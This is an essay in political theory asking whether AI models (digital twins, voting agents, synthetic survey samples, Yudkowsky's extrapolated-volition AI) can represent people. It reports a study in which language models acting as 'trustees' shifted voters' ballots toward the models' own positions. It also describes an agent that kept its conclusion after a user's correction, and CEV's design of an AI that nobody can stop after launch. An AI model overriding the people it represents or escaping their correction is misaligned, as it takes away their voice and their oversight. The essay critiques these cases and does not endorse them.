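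Suppose the estimate is that she would agree to that too. The second step then faces an objection that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin made in the 1970s to John Rawls, who had derived principles of justice from what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) explains the reasoning behind this objection, which is that consenting is the use of a power, and a power has no effect unless someone uses it. For example, a landlord can't collect rent on a lease that Ana would have signed but didn't.

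Yet hypothetical consent sometimes seems to matter. In one of Enoch's cases, an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion and would agree to it if she were awake. In another, a walker is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A bystander who doesn't share her language holds her back against her will, because an interpreter would arrive too late. Treating the patient and restraining the walker both seem permissible.

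A defender of CEV could say that Ana is like the walker. But the bystander uses force only because he doesn't have time to explain the danger, whereas officials have time to show Ana the evidence on air pollution. If she still said no, Yudkowsky's own rule for dealings between people would support her refusal. He thinks nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition when Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good.

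Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a powerful AI, which might have neither failing. Without those failings, its estimate of Ana would be more trustworthy, but she still wouldn't have agreed.

Enoch raises a second difficulty. Suppose the unconscious patient would consent to the transfusion because she wants to go on living. Her wish to live then seems to justify the transfusion directly, and her hypothetical consent adds nothing. Similarly, if an idealised Ana would accept the charge because traffic fumes do harm, that harm is the argument for the charge. Officials can make that argument in public without attributing it to Ana.

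Enoch answers both difficulties by separating two things that people value in autonomy. Hypothetical consent can't provide *sovereignty*, which is having the say over one's own affairs, but it can help with *nonalienation*, which is living in keeping with one's deep commitments. If two unconscious patients need blood and one is a Jehovah's Witness who rejects transfusions, what each would say gives the doctor a reason to treat them differently, though neither can exercise any power at the moment.

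An accurate model of Ana's deep commitments could likewise help officials choose a policy that conflicts less with them. The officials could then honestly tell her that they had tried to respect what she cares about. But a referendum exists to give voters a say, so hypothetical consent can't replace Ana's vote.

### What happens if people would reject CEV

Yudkowsky foresaw that people might not want an AI to act on their extrapolated wishes. If the extrapolation shows that people would reject the arrangement, the AI replaces itself with something they would want instead, or shuts down in an orderly way. He calls this an escape hatch and thinks it needs no special clause, because it follows from the AI's goal. For example, the AI might learn to predict people well, predict that they wouldn't want a machine without a soul to predict them, and then stop.

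This protects humanity as a whole better than it protects Ana, whose idealised self could reject the arrangement and be outweighed. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that 5 per cent of people would, on reflection, oppose imposing anything on others without their consent. Those people could not opt out individually. He defends starting with a collective procedure because it could later give way to an individual one, but not the other way round.

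Even for humanity as a whole, the escape hatch is circular. People's agreement is supposed to license the AI to act on its model of them, but the only evidence that they agree comes from that model. If a flaw in the model made idealised people more trusting of AI than they really would be, the model would wrongly show them accepting extrapolation, and the AI would carry on.

Yudkowsky answers a related worry about who decides what counts as wiser. The AI can't begin by asking how people would define wisdom if they were wiser, but it can ask how they would define it if they knew more and thought faster, then ask those improved selves the same question, and so on. The calculation therefore starts from people as they are now, but this doesn't show that they have permitted anyone to start it.

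The best reply is that every procedure starts from something nobody chose, and if that ruled out authority, no parliament would have any. "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," Yudkowsky writes, and he points out that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. Somebody has to decide who may vote in a country's first election before there are voters to ask, and most citizens are born under a constitution they never approved.

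It isn't enough to object that programmers would choose CEV's first rules, since those rules could later change. But citizens who inherit a constitution can amend it by voting, and their votes don't depend on what its drafters thought they wanted. CEV's rules would change in response to modelled wishes. Yudkowsky expects CEV to give way to direct voting once people are wise enough, but the extrapolation would also determine when that was. He considers having a "Last Judge" inspect the result before launch and approve or reject it, which would add one actual person's answer.

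Yudkowsky also claims less for CEV than some of its defenders might. He writes that it has no moral authority and that a person who disagrees with it has no duty to change her mind. He is willing to hold the organisation that builds it, and its donors, morally responsible for what it fixes. He describes its likely role as emergency first aid. That suggests a justification other than authorisation, since a rescuer can be right to act without anyone's permission. This justification would cover preventing a catastrophe much more easily than introducing a road charge.

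### Theories that need no authorisation from the represented

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even multinational corporations can act as citizens' representatives, though nobody elected them. Three political theorists have developed accounts of representation that allow for representatives whom the represented never authorised.

Under the audience-acceptance account in Andrew Rehfeld's *Towards a General Theory of Political Representation* (2006), someone is a representative if the relevant audience recognises them as one by its own rules. The relevant audience depends on the representative's role. For delegates to the United Nations, it is the General Assembly, which must accept their credentials. The Assembly accepts delegates from governments that have never held a fair election, and those delegates speak and vote for their countries.

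If this account extends to software, Ana's authorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for representation. Her twin would represent her once the electoral authority counts its ballot, just as the synthetic sample would represent residents once the ministry accepts it. Her instructed agent would not represent her in the online deliberation if the city's rules admit only human participants, even though she appointed it.

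Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2010) treats representation as a claim that someone makes to an audience. The maker of the claim presents a *subject* as standing for an *object*, a particular picture of some people. The people themselves, the *referent*, may not recognise the picture. In the first case, the ministry is the maker, the synthetic sample is the subject, the object might be "residents who would accept a lower charge", and the referent is the actual residents, including Ana.

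Anyone can make such a claim, but for Saward its democratic legitimacy depends on whether the people it concerns accept it under conditions that let them judge it freely. They can accept it after the fact, so no prior appointment is needed. The ministry's claim can't meet this condition while the residents don't know about it. Ana's failure to vote doesn't count as accepting her twin, because she may never have heard of it. She accepted the instructed agent by appointing it. Acceptance of the extrapolated target by idealised people doesn't count, since the claim concerns actual people. If most of the actual people freely accepted the claim, it would have some legitimacy despite Ana's objection.

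Wendy Salkin's *Speaking for Others* (2024) is about informal representatives, who speak or act for a group without being elected or otherwise formally selected. An audience can make someone an informal representative without the group's agreement, and sometimes without that person's. For example, a reporter might phone one resident after a flood and treat her answers as the neighbourhood's view, which gives her some power over how others see her neighbours. Salkin argues that people with such power have duties to those they represent, such as consulting them and listening to their criticism, even if the group never authorised anyone to represent it.

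On this approach, a ministry still has obligations to residents even if it admits that nobody authorised its synthetic sample. A model can't owe anybody anything, so the duties would fall on the people who built it or presented it as the residents' voice. They would have to tell the residents about it and listen when they disputed its answers. The company behind Ana's twin would owe her at least as much, but these duties don't give the company a right to cast her vote. Salkin's informal representatives mostly influence what others think and do, whereas the twin's ballot and the extrapolated target settle matters directly.

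Suppose the instructed agent is the only participant that mentions night shifts, and the others start to treat it as speaking for night workers in general. Only Ana authorised it, and only to speak for her. She may then owe it to the other night workers to try to find out what they think, or at least to make clear that the agent speaks only for her.

### Whether AI developers could be the audience that counts

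Rehfeld's account gives a strange result for CEV. A delegate needs an assembly to seat her, and a twin needs an official to count its ballot, but an AI powerful enough to carry out its decisions alone needs nobody's acceptance once it is running. The developers' acceptance matters because they decide whether to start it. On Rehfeld's terms, they could therefore be the relevant audience, and humanity would then have a representative because one team of engineers had accepted a model in that role.

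That may accurately describe who would hold the power, but it gives Ana no reason to regard the AI's decisions as hers. The General Assembly can turn away a delegate sent by a government, whereas developers who accept their own model are both making the claim to represent humanity and judging it. In Saward's terms, humanity's acceptance would make the claim legitimate, and the developers are only a tiny part of humanity. Salkin's approach would give them duties to everyone else.

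Developers could instead put the plan to a worldwide vote before launch. A vote in favour would be an actual authorisation, and it could bind Ana even if she voted against it, as an ordinary referendum does. Slater's conditions would still require voters to understand what they were approving, which would be hard if, as Yudkowsky allows, some extrapolated wishes are incomprehensible to the people who supposedly have them. Voters would also need further chances to renew or withdraw their approval, so a single vote to start an AI that nobody could later stop would not be enough.

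## Checking whether the person can correct, refuse or dismiss the model

Authorisation settles who may act for a person, but accountability matters too because even a well-chosen representative can later get things wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two meanings of accountability: giving an account of what one has done, and facing sanctions for it.

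Explanation and the power to remove can each exist without the other. Voters can't remove US Supreme Court justices, who publish reasons for their rulings, but they can remove a member of parliament who never explained a vote. Mansbridge calls one-way explanation narrative accountability. In deliberative accountability, both sides ask and answer questions, which lets them find out whether they still agree. If a company emailed Ana the reasons for her twin's vote, that would be narrative accountability. It would be deliberative if she could reply that the reasons were wrong and the company had to answer.

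### Choosing a representative who needs little watching

Sanctions matter most when a representative would otherwise do something voters don't want. *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins* (Mansbridge, 2005) describes an alternative to sanctions, the selection model, in which voters pick a candidate who already wants what they want, then largely leave her alone. The candidate must have her own reasons for pursuing those goals, and voters need good information about those reasons or her past conduct. Mansbridge calls such politicians gyroscopic because they keep to their own course.

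Voters may influence real legislatures more through selection than through sanctions. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, found that when legislators' ideology conflicted with citizens' preferences, they followed their ideology 72 per cent of the time. Legislators who were in competitive districts, were free to stand again or attracted a lot of media attention were no more likely than others to vote as citizens wished. Elections still matter because they decide whose ideology gets into the legislature.

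An AI looks like a good candidate for the selection model. Mansbridge (2008) argues in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* that selection is efficient when agents face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and have to act flexibly. Software that votes on hundreds of measures would meet all three conditions. Ana might choose the agent with the best record of matching people's views and then leave it to vote.

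But a politician's record is about the same person who will be voting next year. A company can replace the language model behind Ana's agent overnight, and the record then describes a different system from the one voting for her. One of Mansbridge's reasons for loose oversight also doesn't apply to the agent. She cites an experiment in which people who had been paid to solve puzzles later did fewer of them without pay than people who had never been paid, and she infers that tight control can spoil public servants' motivation. Nobody has shown that checking a voting agent's work makes the work worse, so Ana only saves time by not checking it.

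Mansbridge also consistently holds that selection is democratic only if voters can fairly easily keep or replace a representative. Ana can keep or replace the agent she appointed, but she never selected her twin, and nobody has offered her a way to get rid of it.

### Politicians who act on predictions

Suppose Ana's member of parliament supports the road charge although most of his voters oppose it. He expects them to be used to it and to like the cleaner air in two years, when he will want their votes. Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, calls this anticipatory representation. The politician acts on what he thinks voters will reward at the next election, rather than on what he promised at the last one.

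Elected politicians therefore already act on predictions of what people will want, so we can't object to Ana's twin just because it does the same. But the politician is predicting how people will vote in a real election, where they can prove him wrong. If they still hate the charge in two years, he may lose his seat. Even so, Mansbridge accepts that anticipatory representation doesn't meet the accountability criteria that theorists developed for politicians who keep or break promises. She thinks it needs its own criteria.

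It is often hard to find an equivalent of an election that lets people correct or dismiss an AI model of them. The ministry consults its synthetic sample to avoid collecting residents' own answers. Residents can vote against the government later, but that vote covers everything it has done, and they may never learn that the sample's answers differed from what they would have said. The predicted ballot is even harder to check. The twin votes only if Ana doesn't, so she never casts a vote that could be compared with the twin's.

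The Encyclopedia lists market accountability among the constraints on unelected organisations, and the company behind the twin is subject to it because it could lose its contract. But its customer is the electoral authority, which might be content with twins that are cheap and cause few complaints.

Ana tests the instructed agent whenever she reads what it has submitted. CEV would also be tested, but for nearly everyone the test would come long after the AI had started to act.

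### Who could stop CEV, and when

Yudkowsky thought CEV might work as designed and still harm people. The programmers would choose a tolerant and broad-minded person, the Last Judge, to approve or reject the outcome before launch. Until launch, the programmers could also vote to abandon the AI, but they would not be allowed to edit the result.

The rule is meant to stop a few people from ruling everyone else. A Judge who could strike out the road charge and keep the rest could also strike out anything else, and humanity would end up under one person's preferences. Repeated vetoes can also steer the outcome, since someone who keeps rejecting results will eventually get one that suits her. Yudkowsky would therefore allow about three attempts. Choosing among three results gives the Judge at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, whereas choosing among sixteen would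 give her up to four.

So the Last Judge has a veto, but a crude one, because it applies only to the whole outcome. If the outcome ended disease and also did something monstrous to a minority, the Judge would have to accept both or neither. Yudkowsky points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. He is certain that something about a good future would horrify people today. If he is right, the Judge's horror alone doesn't show that the extrapolation has gone wrong.

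None of this makes the AI accountable to Ana. The programmers appoint the Judge, who owes her no explanation and needn't know she exists. After launch, the programmers give up their special role and, with it, their off switch.

Ana could still disagree with what CEV did, and Yudkowsky offers several possible explanations: she may have missed a good reason, her idealised self may agree with her but have been outweighed by everybody else's, she may be someone who would find fault with anything, or the extrapolation may be wrong.

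If Ana has missed something, she could try to learn more. If she lost fairly, she might put up with the result. If the extrapolation is wrong, somebody ought to stop the AI. To find out which of these is true, she would need to see how the AI reached its result. But Yudkowsky wants a CEV that will "shut up and help". He guesses that people would be hurt if it argued with them or even showed its reasoning, and he fears that they would stop inventing their own philosophies and just ask the machine.

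The fear is reasonable, but silence is a drastic response to it. The Supreme Court deliberates in secret but still publishes its reasons and the facts behind them, which is the kind of transparency Mansbridge favours. An AI could do the same, or could give its reasons only to a panel that investigates complaints. Yudkowsky hoped that if people chose to go on living under CEV, it would set a few background rules that everyone could learn. Ana would then know the rules but not the reasons for them.

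CEV relies instead on predicting people's objections. "If we scream, the rules change," Yudkowsky writes, and if people would predictably scream later, the rules change at once. This is a form of anticipatory representation, but with no election. An actual protest has some weight in the extrapolation, but the predicted horror of the protester's future self can outweigh it.

Yudkowsky expects direct voting to take over eventually, as people's decisions come to match what their idealised selves would want. This voting would be a real sanction, and everyone would share it.

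A person's votes gain force only as they come to agree with the AI's model of her. If the model is badly wrong about Ana, her votes will keep contradicting it, which by CEV's own standard would suggest she wasn't ready, so they would count least when she most needed them. Children also have to wait for the vote, but they get it at 18 whatever their parents think of their judgement. A fixed date would protect Ana better, but it would also tie humanity to a rule the programmers had written, which Yudkowsky was trying to avoid.

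### Agents that their owners can correct

Other designers let the person control the system while it is running. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, imagines a direct democracy in which every citizen has an agent that votes on every bill. Each citizen decides how much freedom her agent has and can step in on any matter she cares about. Lavi assumes that engineers have made the agents reliable, but warns that propagandists could still target the agents' sources of information. Setting up the system would also require leaders who have enough power to build it but don't want to keep that power, which Lavi admits is close to a paradox.

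Privacy may be a harder problem than Lavi allows. Ana can correct her agent's votes only if some record links them to her, and anyone who gets hold of that record can see how she voted. Lavi replies that armies and banks protect their secrets, and that people care less about political privacy than they used to. But a secret ballot also prevents an employer or a husband from demanding proof of how someone voted, and Ana could easily meet that demand if a page listed all her votes.

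The proxy that Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe in the AI Frontiers excerpt has a more detailed procedure for handling mistakes. When it can't tell what its owner would want, it asks her. It can also guess her answer to a real or invented policy question and check the guess with her. If the guess is wrong, its settings change so that it consults her more often, and she learns how far to trust it. Schneier and Sanders worry that people might start to believe the AI's version of their preferences. If that happened, an owner's approval would no longer be much of a check.

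*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) recommends that an agent voting a shareholder's shares notify her of each vote as it happens, explain it, and take corrections. The explanation helps only if it describes what actually produced the vote. Its plausibility doesn't show that it does, because a language model can write a plausible case for either side.

The best evidence of how people use such controls comes from Habermolt, a deliberation platform that Low and colleagues built. When an agent acts on its own, it joins only deliberations for which its memory of the user seems to contain enough information. The user can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it interviews her on the topic first. A voting rule picks the winning consensus statement from the agents' rankings. When someone adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing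 ranking. Until the agents next update their rankings, a user's ranking therefore includes a statement that neither she nor her agent has considered.

The platform recalculates the result whenever a user edits what her agent has produced, but only 8 of 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent had ever revised one.

Other results make it doubtful that the agents were usually right. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike (an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical) than opinions that followed an interview on the topic (0.649), though the comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, although nearly all the agents had plenty in memory. Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive. These results suggest that the language model's own habits were crowding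 out what the agent knew about its user.

The winning statements also gave users little to object to. Low and colleagues had two language models compare ten ways of producing a group statement. Habermolt's method ranked first for matching the agents' views, but its statements scored only about 2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. A user who skims a general call for transparency has no reason to suspect that her agent has misrepresented her.

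Those who did complain often wanted their agent to make less confident claims. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted a second option mentioned alongside the one the agent favoured, and one couldn't understand the agent's expert prose. Correction didn't always work. One user disputed an argument for world government by pointing out that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent rewrote the argument to concede this point but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up.

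A successful correction usually changes the agent's memory and therefore its later opinions. But opinions the agent has already given in other deliberations stay the same unless the user finds and changes each one, and there are more of these to find the more the agent has done for her. The platform also can't tell whether she is fixing a mistake or has changed her mind, and only a mistake counts against the agent.

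The weekly email that flags one risky action can miss actions based on a mistaken memory, because a language model chooses which action to flag by comparing what the agent did with what is in its memory. Suppose Ana once praised a cycle lane and her agent's memory records that she favours any measure against cars. If the agent then gave an opinion in favour of the road charge, that opinion would match the memory, and the email would flag a different action.

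Habermolt's statements don't become law, and people might check an agent more closely if it cast real votes. They might also trust it too much. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a study in which people developed agents to represent their preferences about household energy, warns that helping to make an agent may lead people to overtrust it. Participants could edit or delete their agent's description of them. The researcher also planned to ask the agents and their owners the same survey questions, which is a better check than asking an owner whether her agent's answers look right.

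### Finding twenty wrong votes

Suppose the electoral authority lets Ana's twin vote on 200 measures a year and lets her see how it voted. Suppose also that the twin votes as she would have 90 per cent of the time, which is optimistic on current evidence. It still casts 20 votes a year that she would have cast the other way, and nothing in the record shows which ones they are.

Ana might need 15 minutes to read about a measure, make up her mind and compare her answer with the twin's. Checking 200 measures this way would take 50 hours, about as long as voting on all of them herself. If she checks one randomly chosen vote a week, she can expect to find about 5 of the 20 mistakes. If she checks only ten in the year, she has roughly a one-in-three chance of finding no mistakes and concluding that the twin is excellent.

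It would help if the twin flagged the votes it was least sure about. If it flagged 40 votes, including 12 of its mistakes, Ana could spend ten hours checking them and correct all 12, which would raise the twin's accuracy to 96 per cent. The other 8 mistakes would remain, because the twin made them with high confidence and didn't flag them. A model with little information about someone tends to predict what similar people think, so many of these 8 are likely to be votes on which Ana differs from people like her, and they could easily be the ones she cares about most.

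Correcting the cause of mistaken votes can be less work than correcting each vote. If 6 of the mistakes come from the false note about measures against cars, one edit could prevent similar mistakes next year. Low and colleagues want agents' memories to consist of separate entries that users can trace to the opinions they shaped, which would make such a note much easier to find. But this year's mistakes still stand unless the authority keeps votes open long enough for her to change them.

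Ana's twin is harder for other people to check than her member of parliament, though a defender of the twin could fairly reply that 180 votes out of 200 may be a better match than she gets from him. His votes are public and affect thousands of constituents, so she can leave most of the watching to journalists, opponents and pressure groups. Mansbridge borrows a comparison from the political scientists Matthew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, in which oversight can work like a police patrol, which checks continually, or like a fire alarm, which someone sets off on noticing a problem. Fire alarms spare most people the work of checking because one person's discovery serves everybody. Researchers might discover that a company's twins get night workers wrong in general, but only Ana can say that hers has voted against her wishes.

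Checking is also harder for some people than others. Lechterman notes in *The Perfect Politician* that direct democracy, automated or not, might favour citizens with more education and leisure, whereas politicians who compete for votes are in principle accountable to all their constituents equally. A retired lawyer can review her agent's votes more easily than Ana, who works night shifts.

### What each control can repair

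Viewing the record is only one of the controls that designers could give Ana.

| Control | What it repairs | What attention it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | Her ignorance of what the agent did | Reading every act, or a summary she has to trust | She doesn't look, or the stated reason isn't the real one |
| Correct | A false belief about her, and later acts based on it | Finding the error and explaining it | Past acts stand, or the rewrite keeps the error |
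| Override | One decision, before it counts | Hearing of it in time and forming a view | The notice comes too late or among too many others |
| Withdraw | Every later act of an agent she doesn't want | Little, unless she then takes part herself | She is left with no voice in the decision |
| Appeal | A dispute that she and the operator can't settle | Gathering evidence and waiting | Nobody independent hears it, or the result is already final |

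Ana can override her agent with the least effort when she knows in advance which subjects matter to her. She could tell it never to vote on transport without asking her, and then ignore most of the other notices. Dismissing the agent takes little attention, but if other people's agents are voting on 200 measures a year, it leaves her worse off than when nobody had one. For the predicted ballot, a right to refuse would be most useful before the twin's first vote, and the authority would have to tell her that the twin exists.

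Low and colleagues let a user change what her own agent did, but they don't describe an independent body that could settle a dispute. Ana would need one if the company insisted that her twin was right, or if she noticed a mistake after the count. Such appeals would be hard to judge, because once the result is known, anyone on the losing side has a reason to claim that their twin got their views wrong, and only Ana can say what she would have chosen. An authority could reduce the problem by privately showing each person how their twin would vote, a few weeks before the count, and accepting any change they made.

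Ana can't appeal against the synthetic sample in that way, because it makes no prediction about her in particular. Residents could still act together. Mansbridge suggests that a petition with enough signatures should trigger a compulsory public hearing, where the officials responsible for an unpopular policy must answer questions and explain their reasons. At a hearing on the road charge, residents could ask the ministry what it had asked its 2,000 synthetic respondents, and why none of the questions was about night buses.

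## Checking whether the model acts for the person

Substantive representation, or acting for people, depends on what a representative does between being appointed and being dismissed. A ministry could answer every question at a public hearing without having acted for the residents. An official might admit, for example, that he set the road charge to suit the finance department.

Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) defines representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". The representative must act on independent judgement, yet the represented must in some sense act through her. Andeweg and Thomassen's *Modes of Political Representation* (2005) quotes Pitkin's conclusion that there must therefore be no serious and persistent conflict between the representative and the represented. If conflict arises, the representative has to explain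 why following people's wishes would be bad for them. The represented must also be capable of action and judgement.

A postal worker who carries Ana's ballot to the count doesn't represent her, because he decides nothing. A guardian who manages a toddler's inheritance makes many decisions, but the toddler can't judge them, so the guardian is looking after the toddler rather than representing the toddler in Pitkin's sense.

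On Fossen's reading of Pitkin, a responsive representative follows her best judgement of people's interests, even when it differs from what they want, but accepts that it may be mistaken and lets them dispute it. Both she and the people she represents can be wrong about their interests, so neither side's judgement is final. She owes them a justification in terms of their interests, but they don't owe her one. If she ignores all criticism, she isn't representing them, even if she happens to be right about what is good for them.

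A representative can be responsive even when voters cannot sanction her. For example, a member of parliament who is about to retire no longer needs votes, but she can still read voters' letters and change her mind.

Pitkin requires that people be able to form and express wishes, and that their representative be ready to follow those wishes unless the people's own interests give her a good reason not to. She doesn't expect people to issue constant instructions, or even to have a wish about every matter. This helps defenders of digital twins. Ana has no opinion on most of the 200 measures her twin might vote on in a year, and her silence alone doesn't show that it has failed to represent her. But the twin isn't ready to respond if she does speak up.

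The synthetic sample doesn't act for anyone, but the ministry does, and the sample might help by giving it information. According to Pitkin, political representation belongs to a whole system of institutions, not to each part separately. A government could therefore represent residents well if it used synthetic answers to spot neglected problems and then dealt with residents' objections.

### Replacing a person without changing the outcome

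The most careful formal account on which a model can itself be a representative is the outcome test in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. Jarrett and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, measure how much a group's expected outcome changes when a model takes a person's place:

$$
\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\,Q(\omega),\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\tilde{\pi},\tau)}\,Q(\omega)\Big)
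$$

where $\pi^*$ is how the real participants behave and $\tilde{\pi}$ is how the group behaves when models replace some or all of them. The decision rule is $\tau$, and $f$ gives the probability of each outcome $\omega$ under that rule. $Q$ gives the value of an outcome to each participant, $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over possible outcomes, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the size of the gap between the two averages.

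The tester looks for the decision rule and the way of valuing outcomes that make the replacement matter most. The score is how much the replacement matters in that case, so a perfect score is zero.

Jarrett and colleagues prefer the outcome test to requiring a clone, which says everything the person would say with the same probability. In their view, requiring a clone is too strict because a representative doesn't need to reproduce tone and spelling if the decision rule ignores them. They also think that checking each utterance separately can miss small errors that build up during a discussion and lead the group to a different outcome. They prove that every exact clone passes the outcome test, and that some models pass without being clones when the rule ignores part of what people say.

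They tried the idea on groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom who were looking for consensus on political questions, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. Each person wrote an opinion, and an AI mediator drafted a joint statement. Each person then critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it. The data covered 1,662 sessions and 2,290 people. The researchers fine-tuned language models on 1,332 sessions to write the critiques, and tested them on the other 330, which involved different people and questions.

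The models did best when they could read the person's opinions and critiques on other questions, and much worse when they had only demographic facts. The researchers judged the outcomes with another AI model, which estimated how strongly each person would agree with the revised statement. Estimated agreement fell little or not at all when critiques from fine-tuned models replaced people's own, but it fell significantly when the critiques came from models without the fine-tuning.

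They also used an AI judge to compare the revised statements with those based on the real critiques. When a model replaced one randomly chosen person, even the small model without fine-tuning came within 13 per cent of the best possible result. When models replaced the whole group, the gap grew to 30 per cent. The researchers think the gap was smaller when only one person was replaced probably because the mediator disregards critiques that differ greatly from the rest.

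That explanation is a problem for anyone who wants to use the test to show that a person was represented. Replacing someone whose critique is unlike all the others changes the outcome least, even though she has the most to lose from a bad substitute.

The models also had an easier task than a full representative would. They wrote only the critique, and they were given the person's opinion on the question. One participant, for instance, warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people out of the country. The larger fine-tuned model made the same point in its critique, but the smaller one agreed with the draft.

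Nobody asked the participants whether the models' critiques spoke for them. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be the strongest evidence, and they recommend collecting it. They aim to simulate groups so that designers can improve decision procedures before using them on people, and they write that they are not advocating the models as "substitutes for human accountability in decision-making". An official who cited their results to tell Ana she had been represented would be claiming more than the researchers do.

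### A model that always votes the wrong way

A model that always votes against a person's wishes can pass the outcome test in a small group as well as a large electorate. Suppose five neighbours vote on whether to close their street to cars. Four vote yes and Ana votes no. If the model votes yes in her place, the proposal still passes.

Jarrett and colleagues' formula avoids this result if it covers more than one decision rule. The table keeps everyone's vote the same, changes only the rule, and counts adoption as 1 and rejection as 0.

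| Decision rule | Chance of adoption with Ana | Chance of adoption with the model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One ballot drawn at random | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The formula takes the largest gap, which is 1, so the model fails as badly as it could.

This repair works only if someone chooses a good set of rules. If the set contains only majority voting, the contrary model still passes. If it contains every conceivable rule, one of them might decide the outcome by the third word of Ana's written statement, and a model would have to reproduce her wording to pass, which is close to requiring a clone again. A sensible set would include rules under which Ana's opinions matter but her phrasing doesn't. To choose one, the designers have to decide what about Ana is worth representing, and she may disagree with them. They also need to know how she would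 behave under each rule, which is hard to learn unless she takes part in some trials.

Even with an ideal set of rules, the formula has no place for Ana once the model has replaced her. Pitkin's definition involves two parties who can disagree, whereas the formula compares two possible occupants of one seat. If Ana arrives halfway through and objects to what the model is doing, the formula doesn't determine how the model should respond. Designers could add her as an extra participant who instructs the model, but the comparison would then have no clear baseline, because in the original decision Ana spoke for herself and had no representative to instruct.

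### Acting as the person would have acted

Pitkin rejects an older version of the same idea, that a representative should act as if the person she represents were acting, though she finds it tempting. It makes little sense for a whole constituency, since nobody can deliberate or bargain as if she were several hundred thousand people.

Doing what the person would do fails as a test of representation even for one person. In Pitkin's example, Jones is bad with numbers and sends someone to a financial conference in his place. The representative asks what Jones would do. Jones would give up on the numbers and probably make the wrong decision, but his representative has no duty to make that wrong decision for him.

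A representative who chose well for Jones would fail the outcome test, because the result would differ from the one Jones would have produced. The test is reasonable if the purpose is to simulate Jones. But Ana might appoint an agent because it knows the consultation's rules better than she does and could win an exemption she wouldn't have thought to ask for.

If imitation is the wrong standard, the representative can do either what Jones wants or what is best for him. Political theorists call a representative who follows people's wishes a delegate, and one who follows her own judgement of what is best a trustee. The classic defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. Burke was replying to a colleague who had spoken in favour of binding instructions from voters, and he argued that a representative owes voters his judgement and betrays them if he gives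 it up for their opinion.

Pitkin thinks both sides are partly right. A representative completely cut off from people's wishes doesn't represent them, and neither does one with no judgement of her own. Many politicians also resist choosing between them. When researchers asked Dutch members of parliament in 2001 whether they should follow their party's voters or their own views, 40 per cent said it depends, up from 22 per cent in 1972.

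Andeweg and Thomassen report that 33 per cent of Dutch members of parliament thought it more important to turn citizens' views into policy than to win support for their party's views, compared with 76 to 85 per cent of voters, depending on the survey. An AI built as a trustee, which acts on its own judgement, would therefore be closer to what these politicians wanted than to what their voters wanted.

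### AI models as delegates and trustees

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared how four language models acted as delegates and as trustees. They used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As trustees, they estimated how well a yes vote and a no vote would serve that person in the short and long term, and chose the option with the higher total.

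In one version, the model scored each option from 0 to 100 for six successive five-year periods. The total for an option was

$$
U = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t u_t
$$

where $u_t$ is the score for period $t$, and $\alpha$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the future counts.

Suppose a model scores Ana's vote on the road charge over six periods, giving yes 30, 40, 50, 60, 60 and 60, and no 50, 50, 50, 45, 45 and 45. If $\alpha$ is 1, all periods count equally and yes wins by 300 to 285. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, each period counts half as much as the one before and no wins by about 97 to 76. The model's estimates of the effects on Ana's life are the same in both cases, so her vote depends on the value of $\alpha$, which somebody else has picked.

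The researchers also asked each model for its own position on every policy, without mentioning a voter. On contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, trustees that gave most weight to the long term usually moved towards the model's own position.

| Model or group of imaginary voters | Delegate votes matching the model's own position | Long-term trustee votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
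| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The model's view therefore replaced the predicted wishes of Republicans and people on low incomes most often. Average support for increasing immigration across the models rose from 59 per cent when they acted as delegates to 92 per cent when they acted as trustees.

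The argument for trustees comes from five topics on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. On these topics, most of the trustees moved closer to the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees may make better-informed decisions on well-understood questions but risk paternalism and bias on others.

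The evidence for better decisions is weaker than it looks. On all five topics, the models' own positions already agreed with the experts. A trustee that drifted towards its own opinion would look wise on these topics and biased on the contested ones, even if it hadn't reasoned well about any voter's life. GPT-4o mini's trustee votes on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording of the proposal, which suggests that the reasoning can be unreliable. The voters were also imaginary, as the researchers acknowledge, so nobody could ask them whether the predictions were right or whether the trustees had served them.

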